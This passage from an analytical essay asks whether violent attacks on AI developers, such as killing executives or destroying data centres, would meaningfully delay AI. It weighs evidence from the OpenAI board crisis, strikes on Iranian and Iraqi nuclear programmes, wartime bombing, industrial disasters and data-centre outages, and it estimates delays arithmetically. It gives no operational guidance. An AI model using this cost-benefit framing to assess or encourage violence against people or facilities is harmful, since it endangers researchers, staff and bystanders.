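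The transition failed within days. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive after three days. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

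One of those directors was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had also signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). His testimony is good evidence against the idea that a board can always replace a chief executive. OpenAI had a successor ready, a functioning board and plenty of money, yet Sutskever thought it might not survive.

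The crisis is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a leader died. The staff were demanding their leader's return, which the board could grant. Many also had money at stake, because the company was preparing to let employees sell shares at a high price. After a death, the board would have no decision to reverse, and employees who wanted to protect the value of their shares would have reason to support whoever took over.

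It is also doubtful that OpenAI's collapse would have delayed AI by much. Most of the staff were threatening to move together to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology. They would have lost time moving and rebuilding what they could not take with them, but they would have kept most of their tacit knowledge. OpenAI's competitors would also have kept working in the meantime.

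Twelve days after the crisis began, with it now over, Altman told employees that "we didn't lose a single employee", according to Capital Brief. Sutskever and Murati, two of OpenAI's most senior people, both left the following year. They might have gone anyway, but as in the research on terrorist groups, the apparent effect depends on the period measured, since the crisis appears to have done no damage in its first two weeks but may have led to both departures within a year.

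### What leaders change

Leaders often have more influence over what an organisation does than over whether it survives. Toprani and Prochnicki give the example of Pericles, who persuaded the Athenians to avoid battle with Sparta's stronger army and wait behind their walls. After he died in 429 BC, Athens remained a democracy and elected new leaders, but none had the standing to maintain such an unpopular strategy. The city took greater risks, and eventually lost a huge expedition to Sicily that his strategy would have ruled out.

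The head of an AI company similarly influences how much it spends on safety research, when it releases a model and whether it supports regulation. These decisions could matter a great deal even if a rival would reach the same capability a few weeks later. A successor might be more or less cautious, and an outsider would have trouble predicting which. A board that had just lost its chief executive to violence might well look for someone who promised to defend the company and press ahead, and people inside the company would find it harder to argue for restraint.

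## Did attacks on scientists and plants stop nuclear programmes?

Unlike the deaths and dismissals that economists have studied, government attacks on nuclear programmes were meant to stop a technology, which makes them the closest historical test of the futility argument. Nuclear programmes, like AI laboratories, depend on expensive machines and scarce experts, some of whose knowledge is tacit. The attackers were states with air forces, intelligence agencies and sometimes decades to keep trying. If they gained only months, a lone attacker should expect to gain far less. Delays of many years would weaken the futility argument, at least for a programme with no rival to take over.

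### Nearly a hundred cases

Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have gathered data on nearly 100 instances of states targeting nuclear scientists between 1944 and 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. They count a case if a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists while trying to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four states targeted scientists from nine national programmes. The earliest cases date from the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, partly to use their expertise. Since 1950, states have most often targeted scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

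Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more. A large programme has many other trained people. The dead may become martyrs, and public anger may strengthen support for the government, which may then redouble its efforts.

Iran's record before 2025 fits this conclusion. By Jordan and Whitlark's count, attackers killed ten scientists from its programme between 2007 and early 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The killings did not stop the programme, but nobody knows how much further it would have got without them.

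The same uncertainty affects the whole data set. States target scientists when a programme alarms them, so the programmes in the data were probably advancing already. Johnston dealt with a similar problem by comparing successful attempts on insurgent leaders with failed ones, but nine programmes are too few for that. Jordan and Whitlark's conclusion is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the history, but it does not measure how much the attacks delayed the programmes.

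### What Iran lost in June 2025

During a 12-day war in June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Jordan and Whitlark consider the killings unusual because Israel killed several scientists at once, claimed responsibility and attacked the plants at the same time. The strikes on the scientists also killed their relatives and neighbours.

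Each side described the loss in the way that suited it. An Israeli commander called the killings "a major setback" in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), while the head of Iran's nuclear agency told the same programme that the killings had "zero impact". The president of an Iranian university that had lost five scientists gave a more believable account. He said the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, but that the university could fill it.

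The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear proliferation, makes the case for a lasting loss in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. It accepts that Iran coped with the earlier killings in the long run, but expects recovery to be much harder this time. Its president, David Albright, said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Israel's military listed eleven of the dead as senior nuclear scientists. Nine of them had belonged to the organised weapons effort that Iran closed in 2003, and at least six had been senior managers. The Institute argues that because Iran guarded the programme so closely against leaks, probably only a few people knew the latest developments and how the parts were supposed to work together.

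Some of the Institute's own evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Iranian records from 2003 show that the programme's leaders planned to document everything they had done and to keep their staff. Ten of the eleven men also held university posts, which the programme used to train people it might later recruit. Their average age was 60, so the programme stood to lose a great deal of experience, but the men had already had decades to pass some of it on.

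However, teaching physics is different from teaching weapon design. If Iran did stop most weapons work in 2003, few younger scientists can have practised it. The Institute's argument is therefore plausible for weapon design, but much less convincing for uranium enrichment, which Iran was doing on a large scale until the war began.

The Institute also expects fear to keep scientists away from weapons work, and analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) think it could. Neither has data on how many people have refused such work, and a scientist in Iran may not be free to refuse.

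### Months or years?

Estimates of the total setback range from a few months to "many years". The table below draws on a May 2026 Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco and two CSIS analyses written soon after the 2025 strikes, *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* and *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Answer |
|---|---|---|
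| US intelligence, before the June 2025 strikes | Time to build one bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| US intelligence, after the strikes | Time to build one bomb | About 9 to 12 months |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked first assessment | Setback to the programme | Several months |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms control experts | Time to build one bomb | A year |
| CSIS, if Iran can still use its enriched uranium | Time to make the material for one bomb | 1 to 3 months |
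| CSIS, if Iran has lost that uranium | Time to make the material for one bomb | At least 6 to 12 months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons | "Many years" |

Several of these estimates are compatible because some give the time Iran now needs and others give the time it lost. American intelligence agencies thought that Iran needed three to six months before the strikes and nine to twelve afterwards, which implies a delay of three to nine months.

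Building one bomb is also much easier than rebuilding a whole programme. Before the war Iran ran more than a hundred cascades, groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thought Iran could have a few running again within months. Restoring all of them and the laboratories and factories would take far longer.

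Other differences are disagreements about the facts, above all about what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Israel's commission estimated that the delay would last many years, provided Iran did not regain access to nuclear material. Enriched uranium preserves work already done, much as a checkpoint does in an AI training run. As long as Iran can still use the uranium, it does not have to repeat most of the enrichment, however many centrifuges it has lost.

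This helps to explain why the American estimate did not change after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In May it was still nine to twelve months, Slattery and colleagues reported. The new campaign had mainly targeted conventional forces and Iran's leaders, and the uranium was probably still deep underground. The reporters also noted that the true setback could be longer than the estimate, partly because of the scientists who had died.

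Every figure in the table assumes that Iran tries to build a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that it halted its warhead work in 2003. If a government decides in year *s* to build a bomb and then needs *b* years, it has one in year *s* + *b*. Bombing usually makes *b* longer, but it can also make *s* earlier. Suppose that a government would have decided in year five and needed one more year, so it would have had a bomb in year six. If an attack persuades it to begin at once but stretches the work to three years, it has a bomb in year three, three years earlier than it would have without the attack.

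### Did the attack on Osirak start Iraq's programme?

Something like this may have happened in Iraq. On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Many politicians later praised the attack, and a former Israeli prime minister estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as fifteen years.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that the attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor had little to delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and the US Congressional Research Service estimated that it would most likely have needed ten to thirty years to make enough for one warhead, even if Iraq had evaded every inspection. French technicians worked there continuously, and France supplied the fuel. If the technicians had caught Iraq diverting plutonium, France would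 probably have cut off the fuel.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. In the terms used above, *s* became earlier and *b* became longer. The programme was grossly inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

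Iraq's nuclear programme also became much bigger after the attack on Osirak. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Reiter's figures for its growth, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in people and money. Either is a huge expansion for a country that was fighting a long war with Iran, but more money and staff did not necessarily bring progress. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, describes fitful work until 1987 and thinks Iraq might have had a weapon by the middle or late 1990s.

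It is less certain that the attack caused all of this. Reiter himself writes that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, eighteen months before the attack. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, gave him another reason to want one. "Triggered" may therefore be too strong. It seems safer to say that the attack turned a vague, badly organised ambition into a serious programme, which Iraq might have started later anyway.

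The best argument that the attack worked comes from Kenneth Pollack, a former official at the US National Security Council, who held that it delayed Saddam just long enough. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed, and had to admit UN inspectors, who found the secret programme and dismantled it. But that depended on an invasion that nobody could have foreseen in 1981, and it was the inspectors who ended the programme.

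### Comparing the attacks on plants

Osirak is one of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 that Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) compared in *Attacking the Atom*. They found that peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programmes only modestly and that wartime attacks achieved less. They concluded that bombing was more useful than sceptics thought but less useful than its advocates believed.

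The finding about peacetime rests on only two cases, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The wartime failures are not very good evidence for the futility argument either. Many of those raids missed, or the attackers did not know where the important buildings were, so they don't show that a programme can recover from damage.

Syria is the best counterexample to the argument that attacks are futile. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it. Losing a reactor can end a programme if the country has only one and relies on foreigners to build it. Iraq also lost foreign help when France refused to assist its programme after 1981. In *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) did not expect a strike to end Iran's programme, because it was spread over many sites and Iran had enough experts of its own to rebuild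 fairly quickly.

In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state that has barely begun a nuclear programme may decide after an attack that a bomb isn't worth pursuing. She suggests that a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, and has more reason to, because powerful people have invested in the programme. This pattern fits both Syria and Iraq, but she offers it as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

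Iran's behaviour since 2025 has not clearly confirmed the prediction of a quick recovery. By March 2026 the journalists working with Frontline had found no large-scale rebuilding at the three main sites. But Iran had rebuilt the missile factories that Israel hit in the same war, though it is unclear whether they contained working machinery, and had continued building at a deep underground site that nobody had bombed. Iran could evidently still carry out large projects under threat, so it may have left the nuclear sites in ruins because it expected another attack or had not decided what to do with them.

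### Stuxnet and the rising output

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Many people believe the United States and Israel created the worm. IAEA inspectors were visiting the plant and recording its output at the time, so researchers can check claims about the damage.

Early estimates of the damage were large. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that the worm had probably destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at the plant, and the security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that it might have cost Iran five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*

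Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, compared these claims with the inspectors' data and called the evidence of Stuxnet's effect "circumstantial and inconclusive". Enrichment had increased from year to year, even while the worm was supposedly damaging the plant. According to an analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011), Iran was running fewer cascades, but output rose because it got about 75% more enriched uranium out of each centrifuge. In the second half of 2010 it was producing about 65% more a month than in 2009.

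Rising output does not prove that the worm had no effect, because growth can hide a loss, as it may have done when OpenAI lost researchers. Barzashka acknowledged that output might have risen even faster without Stuxnet. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by the Cato Institute, thought the worm had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The Cato Institute also points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013. That is weaker evidence than the monthly output, because a stock keeps growing even when production slows. But a five-year setback is very hard to reconcile with these figures.

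Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran could then correct, and by leading other governments to believe that the programme was in serious trouble while enrichment continued. This argument is more speculative than her analysis of the output, because she would have to show what those governments would otherwise have done.

### Resolve and secrecy after the strikes

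Iran's leaders have sounded more determined since 2025. State-appointed preachers told worshippers that the bombing had hardened the nation's resolve. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, roughly weapons grade. A government may say such things to gain an advantage in negotiations, so they are poor evidence of its intentions.

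The attacks' effect on inspections is easier to establish. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 war, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

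As a result, outsiders can no longer measure Iran's progress as they could during Stuxnet, and an estimate of nine to twelve months is less reassuring when they don't know whether the work has started.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Iraq and Iran each had one national nuclear programme and no domestic rival close behind, so a six-month delay to the programme would delay the country by six months. In AI, a loss as serious as Iran's would matter less, provided that a close rival could carry on.

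Secrecy makes nuclear programmes more fragile too. The Institute's case for a lasting loss depends on a few people having knowledge that nobody else had. That could be true of a single AI company, since companies now keep more of their methods private, but it is much less likely of the whole industry.

An AI developer would also be less likely than Iraq to lose outside help after an attack. France had political reasons to abandon Iraq's programme once it had been attacked, and few other countries were willing to sell Iraq a reactor. A company that sells chips or lends money to an AI developer would have no such reason to drop a customer that had been attacked.

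Private funding could also make AI less resilient. Saddam Hussein spent heavily on a weapons programme during a war because he thought his security depended on it. Investors want a return, and they can move their money elsewhere if AI looks too dangerous or too expensive to protect. AI researchers can also resign more easily than Iranian scientists can. A government that regarded AI as essential to its security might provide money and guards, but a company may not respond to an attack as defiantly as a state would.

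The Iraqi evidence of an attack backfiring is also a weak reason to predict that violence would speed up AI. The attack on Osirak seems to have hastened Iraq's decision to seek nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI companies committed to building AI years ago and are already spending enormous sums on it. An attack could not persuade them to start, though it might persuade them or their governments to take fewer precautions.

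The comparison with AI also calls for caution because other countries had built nuclear weapons decades before Iraq and Iran began. Iraqi and Iranian scientists therefore knew that the task was possible and roughly what it involved. Researchers at the frontier of AI are trying to do things that nobody has done. Losing a person with an original idea might delay their work more than it would delay a programme repeating an old achievement, unless somebody at another company is about to have the same idea.

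## How fast do industries recover from destruction?

Iran could not simply order new enrichment plants from another country. Most industries can recover more easily, because they have many suppliers and customers, all of whom lose money until production resumes. Premise 2 of the futility argument, that AI developers can replace what they lose, covers machines and buildings as well as people. Bombed university departments in Germany caught up long before the purged ones, but could take until 1961 to do so. Wars, fires and earthquakes provide better evidence of how fast industries recover.

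### What happens after a factory burns down

Customers may notice nothing at first, because their stocks give them time to find new supplies. Meanwhile, other factories can raise output by starting up idle machines or adding a night shift. Customers can also switch to another material or design, give up the uses they value least, or order from new suppliers. Repairs go faster than ordinary building work if a company or government gives them first claim on workers and materials. New investment is usually the slowest remedy, though it may leave the owner with better machines than before.

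These remedies are more effective together than separately. Suppose a fire stops a factory that makes a share *f* of the total supply of some part. Other factories make up a share *c* of the total, and customers manage without a share *u*. The shortfall is *f* − *c* − *u*, so a stock equal to *S* days of normal use lasts *S*/(*f* − *c* − *u*) days. If *f* is 50% and *S* is 40, the stock by itself lasts 80 days, which is far too short if the factory takes six months to rebuild. If other factories make up 10% and customers save 20%, the stock lasts 200 days, which is long enough.

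The American economist Mancur Olson thought that military planners neglected substitution, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. One of his examples was wartime Britain, which had imported nearly two-thirds of its calories before the Second World War. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first months, and British farmers had made up only part of the difference. Yet people ate about as many calories as before the war. The government rationed luxury foods but not bread or potatoes.

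Olson concluded that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", rather than the type of good. People need food to live, but a rich country also uses a lot of it for pleasure, and can give that up first. He therefore criticised economic models in which every product needs fixed amounts of each input. In such a model, a country that loses half its supply of ball bearings also loses half its tank production, because nobody can build a tank with fewer bearings or take bearings from something less important.

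He did not think economic warfare was always pointless. He thought substitution works when an economy is rich and has lost only part of its supply of something. AI fits the first condition well, since its leading developers can outbid most other users of computing power, but the chip shortage leaves little spare capacity.

### German ball bearings

Olson's main example of successful substitution was the German ball-bearing industry. Bearings let machine parts turn with little friction, and Allied analysts thought Germany could not make weapons without them. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town. American bombers attacked the plants in August 1943, and by September output there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the attackers lost so many aircraft that they did not return for four months.

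The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry into the bombing's effects, collected the industry's records and questioned the people who had run German war production. It found that Germany had used almost every remedy available. Manufacturers drew on substantial stocks and redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing. The government appointed an official with unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, and moved some production elsewhere. The machines had also survived much better than the buildings.

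Output did not return to its earlier level until autumn 1944, about a year after the raids. Even so, the Survey found no evidence of "any measurable effect on essential war production". The plants' large loss of output barely affected their customers, as we would expect if the futility argument is right.

But Germany had unusual advantages. Much of its industry worked only one shift a day throughout the war, so it had plenty of idle machinery. A company that already runs its equipment day and night cannot recover by running the surviving machines for longer.

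German aircraft production shows how hard it is to measure a loss in a growing industry. The heaviest attacks on the aircraft plants began in late February 1944, but the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than it had in January. Over the whole year it accepted 39,807, against 15,596 in 1942, before the attacks on the plants began. The total might have been higher without the bombing, since Germany had been planning a large increase. Manufacturers may also have sacrificed quality and spare parts to produce more aircraft. The Survey never established what happened to many of the extra aircraft, and they did not save the air force, which was short of fuel and experienced pilots.

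### Fuel and railways late in the war

The German fuel industry did not recover. Germany had little oil of its own and already depended heavily on synthetic fuel plants as a substitute for imports. These plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when Allied bombers began attacking them in May 1944. Production fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. The armed forces used up most of their stocks within six months, and by early 1945 some German tanks could not move for lack of fuel.

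This happened even though the government put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the plants. The largest plant was partly working again about ten days after the first attack, and its staff restarted it repeatedly after later ones. Over the following year it averaged only 9% of capacity, but keeping output that low took 22 attacks and more than 6,500 bomber flights.

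The loss of transport did even more damage. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944 but only 214,000 in early March 1945. The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy, because factories could not get supplies or deliver their products.

These industries clearly failed to recover, so substitution does not always work. But stopping them took the combined air forces of two major powers, which had 1.3 million people in combat commands at their peak and lost almost 160,000 airmen. The bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany. Allied and Soviet armies were also advancing from both sides, and it was the Soviet army, not bombing, that deprived Germany of its Romanian oil. The economic historians Harrison and Voth describe the modern industrial economy as a tough target, and say that Germany's gave way only after far more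 time and effort than the Allies expected. A lone attacker or small cell could not do anything on this scale.

The Survey also found that bombing demoralised German civilians, who lost faith in victory and wanted the war to end, but that most of them kept going to work. VoxEU argues instead that bombing stiffened resistance in both Germany and Britain. The German workers are a poor guide to how frightened AI researchers would behave, because people in a police state at war cannot safely resign.

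### Bombed cities, decades later

In 2002 the economists Davis and Weinstein published a study of 303 Japanese cities, 66 of which the United States had bombed heavily in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in those cities and killed about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population, mostly because people fled.

To find out whether the cities recovered, they estimated, in simplified form,

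*G(after) = (ρ − 1) × G(war) + other influences*

where *G(war)* is a city's population growth between 1940 and 1947, which was often negative, and *G(after)* is its growth from 1947 onwards. The number *ρ* is the share of the wartime shock that lasted. If *ρ* is 1, a city never makes up its loss, and if it is 0, the city makes up all of it. Populations also change for reasons unrelated to bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings.

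They found that *ρ* was about zero by 1960, so the typical city had regained its relative size within fifteen years of the war. When they allowed for each city's prewar growth rate, they found that the typical city had recovered about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government spending on reconstruction made only a small difference. Even Hiroshima returned to its earlier growth path, though more slowly than most cities. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* found that bombed Japanese cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before the bombing.

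Vietnam was much poorer than Japan, and more bombs fell on Indochina than in all of the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts, taking into account that the heaviest bombing was near the wartime border between north and south. The most heavily bombed districts still had somewhat lower consumption in the early 1990s, but by 2002 they were no worse off in consumption, poverty, literacy or electricity supply. The state had invested more in these districts in the early 1980s, which probably helped. Miguel and Roland reported in a 2023 correction that they had placed the districts about two degrees too far north, but that fixing this left their main findings largely unchanged.

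Recovery isn't automatic, though. *Collateral Damage* (Riano and Valencia Caicedo, 2024) found that heavily bombed areas of neighbouring Laos were still poorer almost fifty years after the war. An increase of one standard deviation in bombing intensity was associated with 7.1% lower output per person. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that bombed cities in West Germany regained their populations much as Japanese cities did, but those in East Germany followed a different path. East and West Germany had very different economies after the war, so recovery may depend as much on a place's institutions as on the damage.

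All of these studies compare places within one country, so they cannot detect a loss that every place shared. If the war made all of Vietnam poorer, the bombed districts could catch up with the others and still be worse off than they would have been without the war. Miguel and Roland point out that income per person in 2005 was more than twice as high in Thailand as in Vietnam, although the war was only one of many differences between the two countries.

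The studies are even less informative about a delay of a few months. Davis and Weinstein measured recovery in 1960 and 1965, so a city that had recovered by 1950 would look the same as one that took until 1959. Returning to normal output also does not make up for lost production. Suppose an industry makes 100 machines a month, loses half its output for six months and then recovers completely. It has made 300 fewer machines than it would have, so it will reach every later total three months late unless it speeds up. Long-run recovery is therefore evidence that destruction cannot stop an industry for good, but almost no evidence about whether it can cause a useful delay.

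### A fire at a Toyota supplier

A factory fire in Japan in 1997 shows in unusual detail how production recovered over days and weeks. The factory was the only source of a small brake part that Toyota used in nearly all of its vehicles. Toyota and the supplier kept only two or three days' stock because they followed the "just-in-time" method, in which parts arrive shortly before use. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs the recovery from interviews with managers at six of the companies involved.

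| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Fire destroys the production lines |
| 3 February | Toyota and its contractors stop 20 of 30 assembly lines |
| 4 February | Nearly all assembly stops, but another company finishes the first substitute parts |
| 6 February | The first assembly plants reopen |
| 10 February | All assembly plants are back to normal |
| 14 March | The original supplier makes 60% of the parts needed |
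| End of March | The original supplier makes nearly all of them |

About 70 companies made the part while the supplier rebuilt its own production. Most had never made it before, and one was a sewing-machine manufacturer. The supplier gave them its design drawings and whatever tools and materials it had saved from the fire. Toyota gave few direct orders, and nobody haggled over payment or rights to the design.

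The fire destroyed the only source of an essential part, and the supplier needed about two months to recover, but Toyota lost much less time. It lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, or four and a half days' output at the planned rate of 15,500 a day. Toyota officials said they later made up most of that through overtime and holiday shifts.

This kind of recovery probably wouldn't happen in every industry. The part was fairly simple, although it needed very precise machining, and the companies that helped had worked together for years. Many were losing money every day that Toyota was closed, and they might have lost future orders if they had refused. AI developers are rivals and would be unlikely to share their designs with each other after a fire. But the futility argument requires only that they continue their own production, not that they restore a competitor's.

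### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and caused an accident at a nuclear power plant. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but the disaster affected firms all over the country. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records of which firms bought from which to trace its effects. They compared firms that had trading partners in the disaster area to firms that had only distant links to it.

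Industrial production in the four prefectures fell by more than 40% from a year earlier. By February 2012 it was about 3.5% below its level just before the earthquake. National production was down 13.4% in April 2011, but its growth rate returned to normal within a year.

The disaster hurt firms elsewhere rather than simply shifting business to them. Sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms whose suppliers were in the disaster area, and by 2.8 points at those firms' own customers. Suppliers to the disaster area also lost sales. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth over the next year by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, the reduction would have been only 0.21 points if the disaster area had had no trading links with the rest of the country.

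Those links also helped firms adapt. In an earlier version of the study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships. Firms evidently rerouted their trade, but not fast enough to prevent the losses from spreading.

The delay from this loss depends on how fast the economy was growing. Japan's economy had grown by an average of 0.6% a year over the previous decade, and at that rate it would take about nine months to grow by 0.47%. At 2.2%, its growth rate in the year after the earthquake, it would take less than three months. The same percentage loss delays a fast-growing industry less, provided the loss does not also slow its growth.

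### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Losses spread further when customers cannot easily buy the same thing elsewhere. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) used about thirty years of major natural disasters in the United States to study what happened to listed companies when a disaster struck the county where one of their suppliers had its headquarters.

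The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, although these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their costs on average. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. The customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards, so they seem to have lost those sales rather than delayed them. Their share prices also fell, by about 1%.

These losses were significant only when the supplier was specialised. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialisation by whether suppliers made goods that differ from one producer to another, by how much they spent on research, and by how many patents they had, and each measure gave the same result. A manufacturer can buy ordinary screws from another supplier, but it may have to wait or redesign its product if it loses its source of a component made to its own design.

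In the study, disasters reduced the sales growth of specialised suppliers no more than that of other suppliers, so it does not show that specialised suppliers take longer to repair their factories. However, a customer's supply recovers more slowly if nobody else can provide the input in the meantime. This limits the argument that industries can replace anything, because advanced industries, including AI, depend on specialised inputs as well as ordinary ones.

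The study is better evidence about individual customers than about whole industries. When a company loses sales because its supplier has had to close, its competitors may gain some of them. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that the customer's other suppliers tended to lose business too, so the harm spread beyond the two firms. But they did not measure how long the disaster delayed the introduction of any new technology, which is what matters here.

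### Accidents at data centres

Accidents at data centres disrupt services for much longer when they damage equipment than when they only interrupt it. On 26 September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in South Korea shut down more than 600 online public services. Fewer than a third were working again two weeks later, and officials were still restoring the last services well into November. About 125,000 civil servants also lost work files, because the storage system had no outside backup.

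Software faults that autumn caused much shorter interruptions. On 20 October a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted websites and apps around the world for about fifteen hours. On 18 November a fault at Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, left many people unable to use ChatGPT or Claude for several hours.

There is no sign that any of these accidents slowed AI development. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the day of the Cloudflare fault, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the following week. This is weak evidence, because companies prepare releases over many months, so the loss of a day or two would not be visible in the release dates. An interruption to a chatbot also need not affect the computers that train the next model. The South Korean fire did far more lasting damage, but it hit government services rather than a company training frontier models.

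A developer that lost a whole data centre might build another, sometimes quickly. In 2024 xAI said it had set up a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in 122 days. That is probably close to the best case, because the company already had a building and a supply of chips. Most large data centres take much longer.

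## How long a delay would one loss cause, and would it matter?

A company that had to rebuild a burned-down data centre might lose months, but the industry would probably lose much less. Simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of the delay from small, ordinary losses, such as a company closing or a building burning down by accident. The estimate depends on whether one treats the industry as a race between companies, a stock of chips or a workforce of researchers.

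### If a company drops out

Suppose four developers would reach some capability in months 10, 11, 13 and 17. If the leader closes today and nothing else changes, the capability arrives in month 11 instead of month 10, a delay of one month. If any of the other three closes instead, there is no delay, because the leader still reaches the capability in month 10.

Nobody knows in advance which company will arrive first. The expected delay from losing a company is therefore the chance that it would have arrived first, multiplied by its average lead when it does. For a company with a 40% chance of arriving first and an average lead of six weeks, that is about two and a half weeks. The lead changed so often in autumn 2026 that no company can have been close to certain to arrive first.

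This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the followers would have progressed just as fast without the leader. The short gaps between developers don't confirm this, because followers may have kept up partly by learning from the leader, as DeepSeek did when o1 showed that reasoning models worked.

Suppose that losing the leader's future results makes everyone else's work take 10% longer. The runner-up then arrives in month 12.1, and the delay grows from one month to about two. The followers would still have everything the leader had already published and would keep learning from each other, so the delay would not grow much further unless they depended more heavily on the leader.

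The leader's closure would also help its rivals. They could hire its staff, rent the chips it had been renting and sell to its customers. If that shortened the runner-up's work by a tenth, the runner-up would arrive in month 9.9, slightly before the leader would have. Nobody has measured either effect, so the estimate of a one-month delay could be too low or too high.

### If some chips are lost

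Losing a share *x* of the world's AI chips leaves 1 − *x* of the stock. If the stock doubles every *T* months, it is back at its old level after *t* months, where

(1 − *x*) × 2^(*t*/*T*) = 1, so *t* = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *x*)).

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of AI computing capacity at seven months. At that rate the industry makes up a 1% loss in about three days and a 5% loss in about 16 days. These are large losses for a single accident. Five percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be a million H100-equivalents, about as much compute as Anthropic had.

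Growth has slowed somewhat since then. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of nearly nine months. At that rate, a 1% loss would take about four days to make up and a 5% loss about 20. Growth may still be slowing, although Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. If capacity doubled only once a year, a 5% loss would take 27 days to make up.

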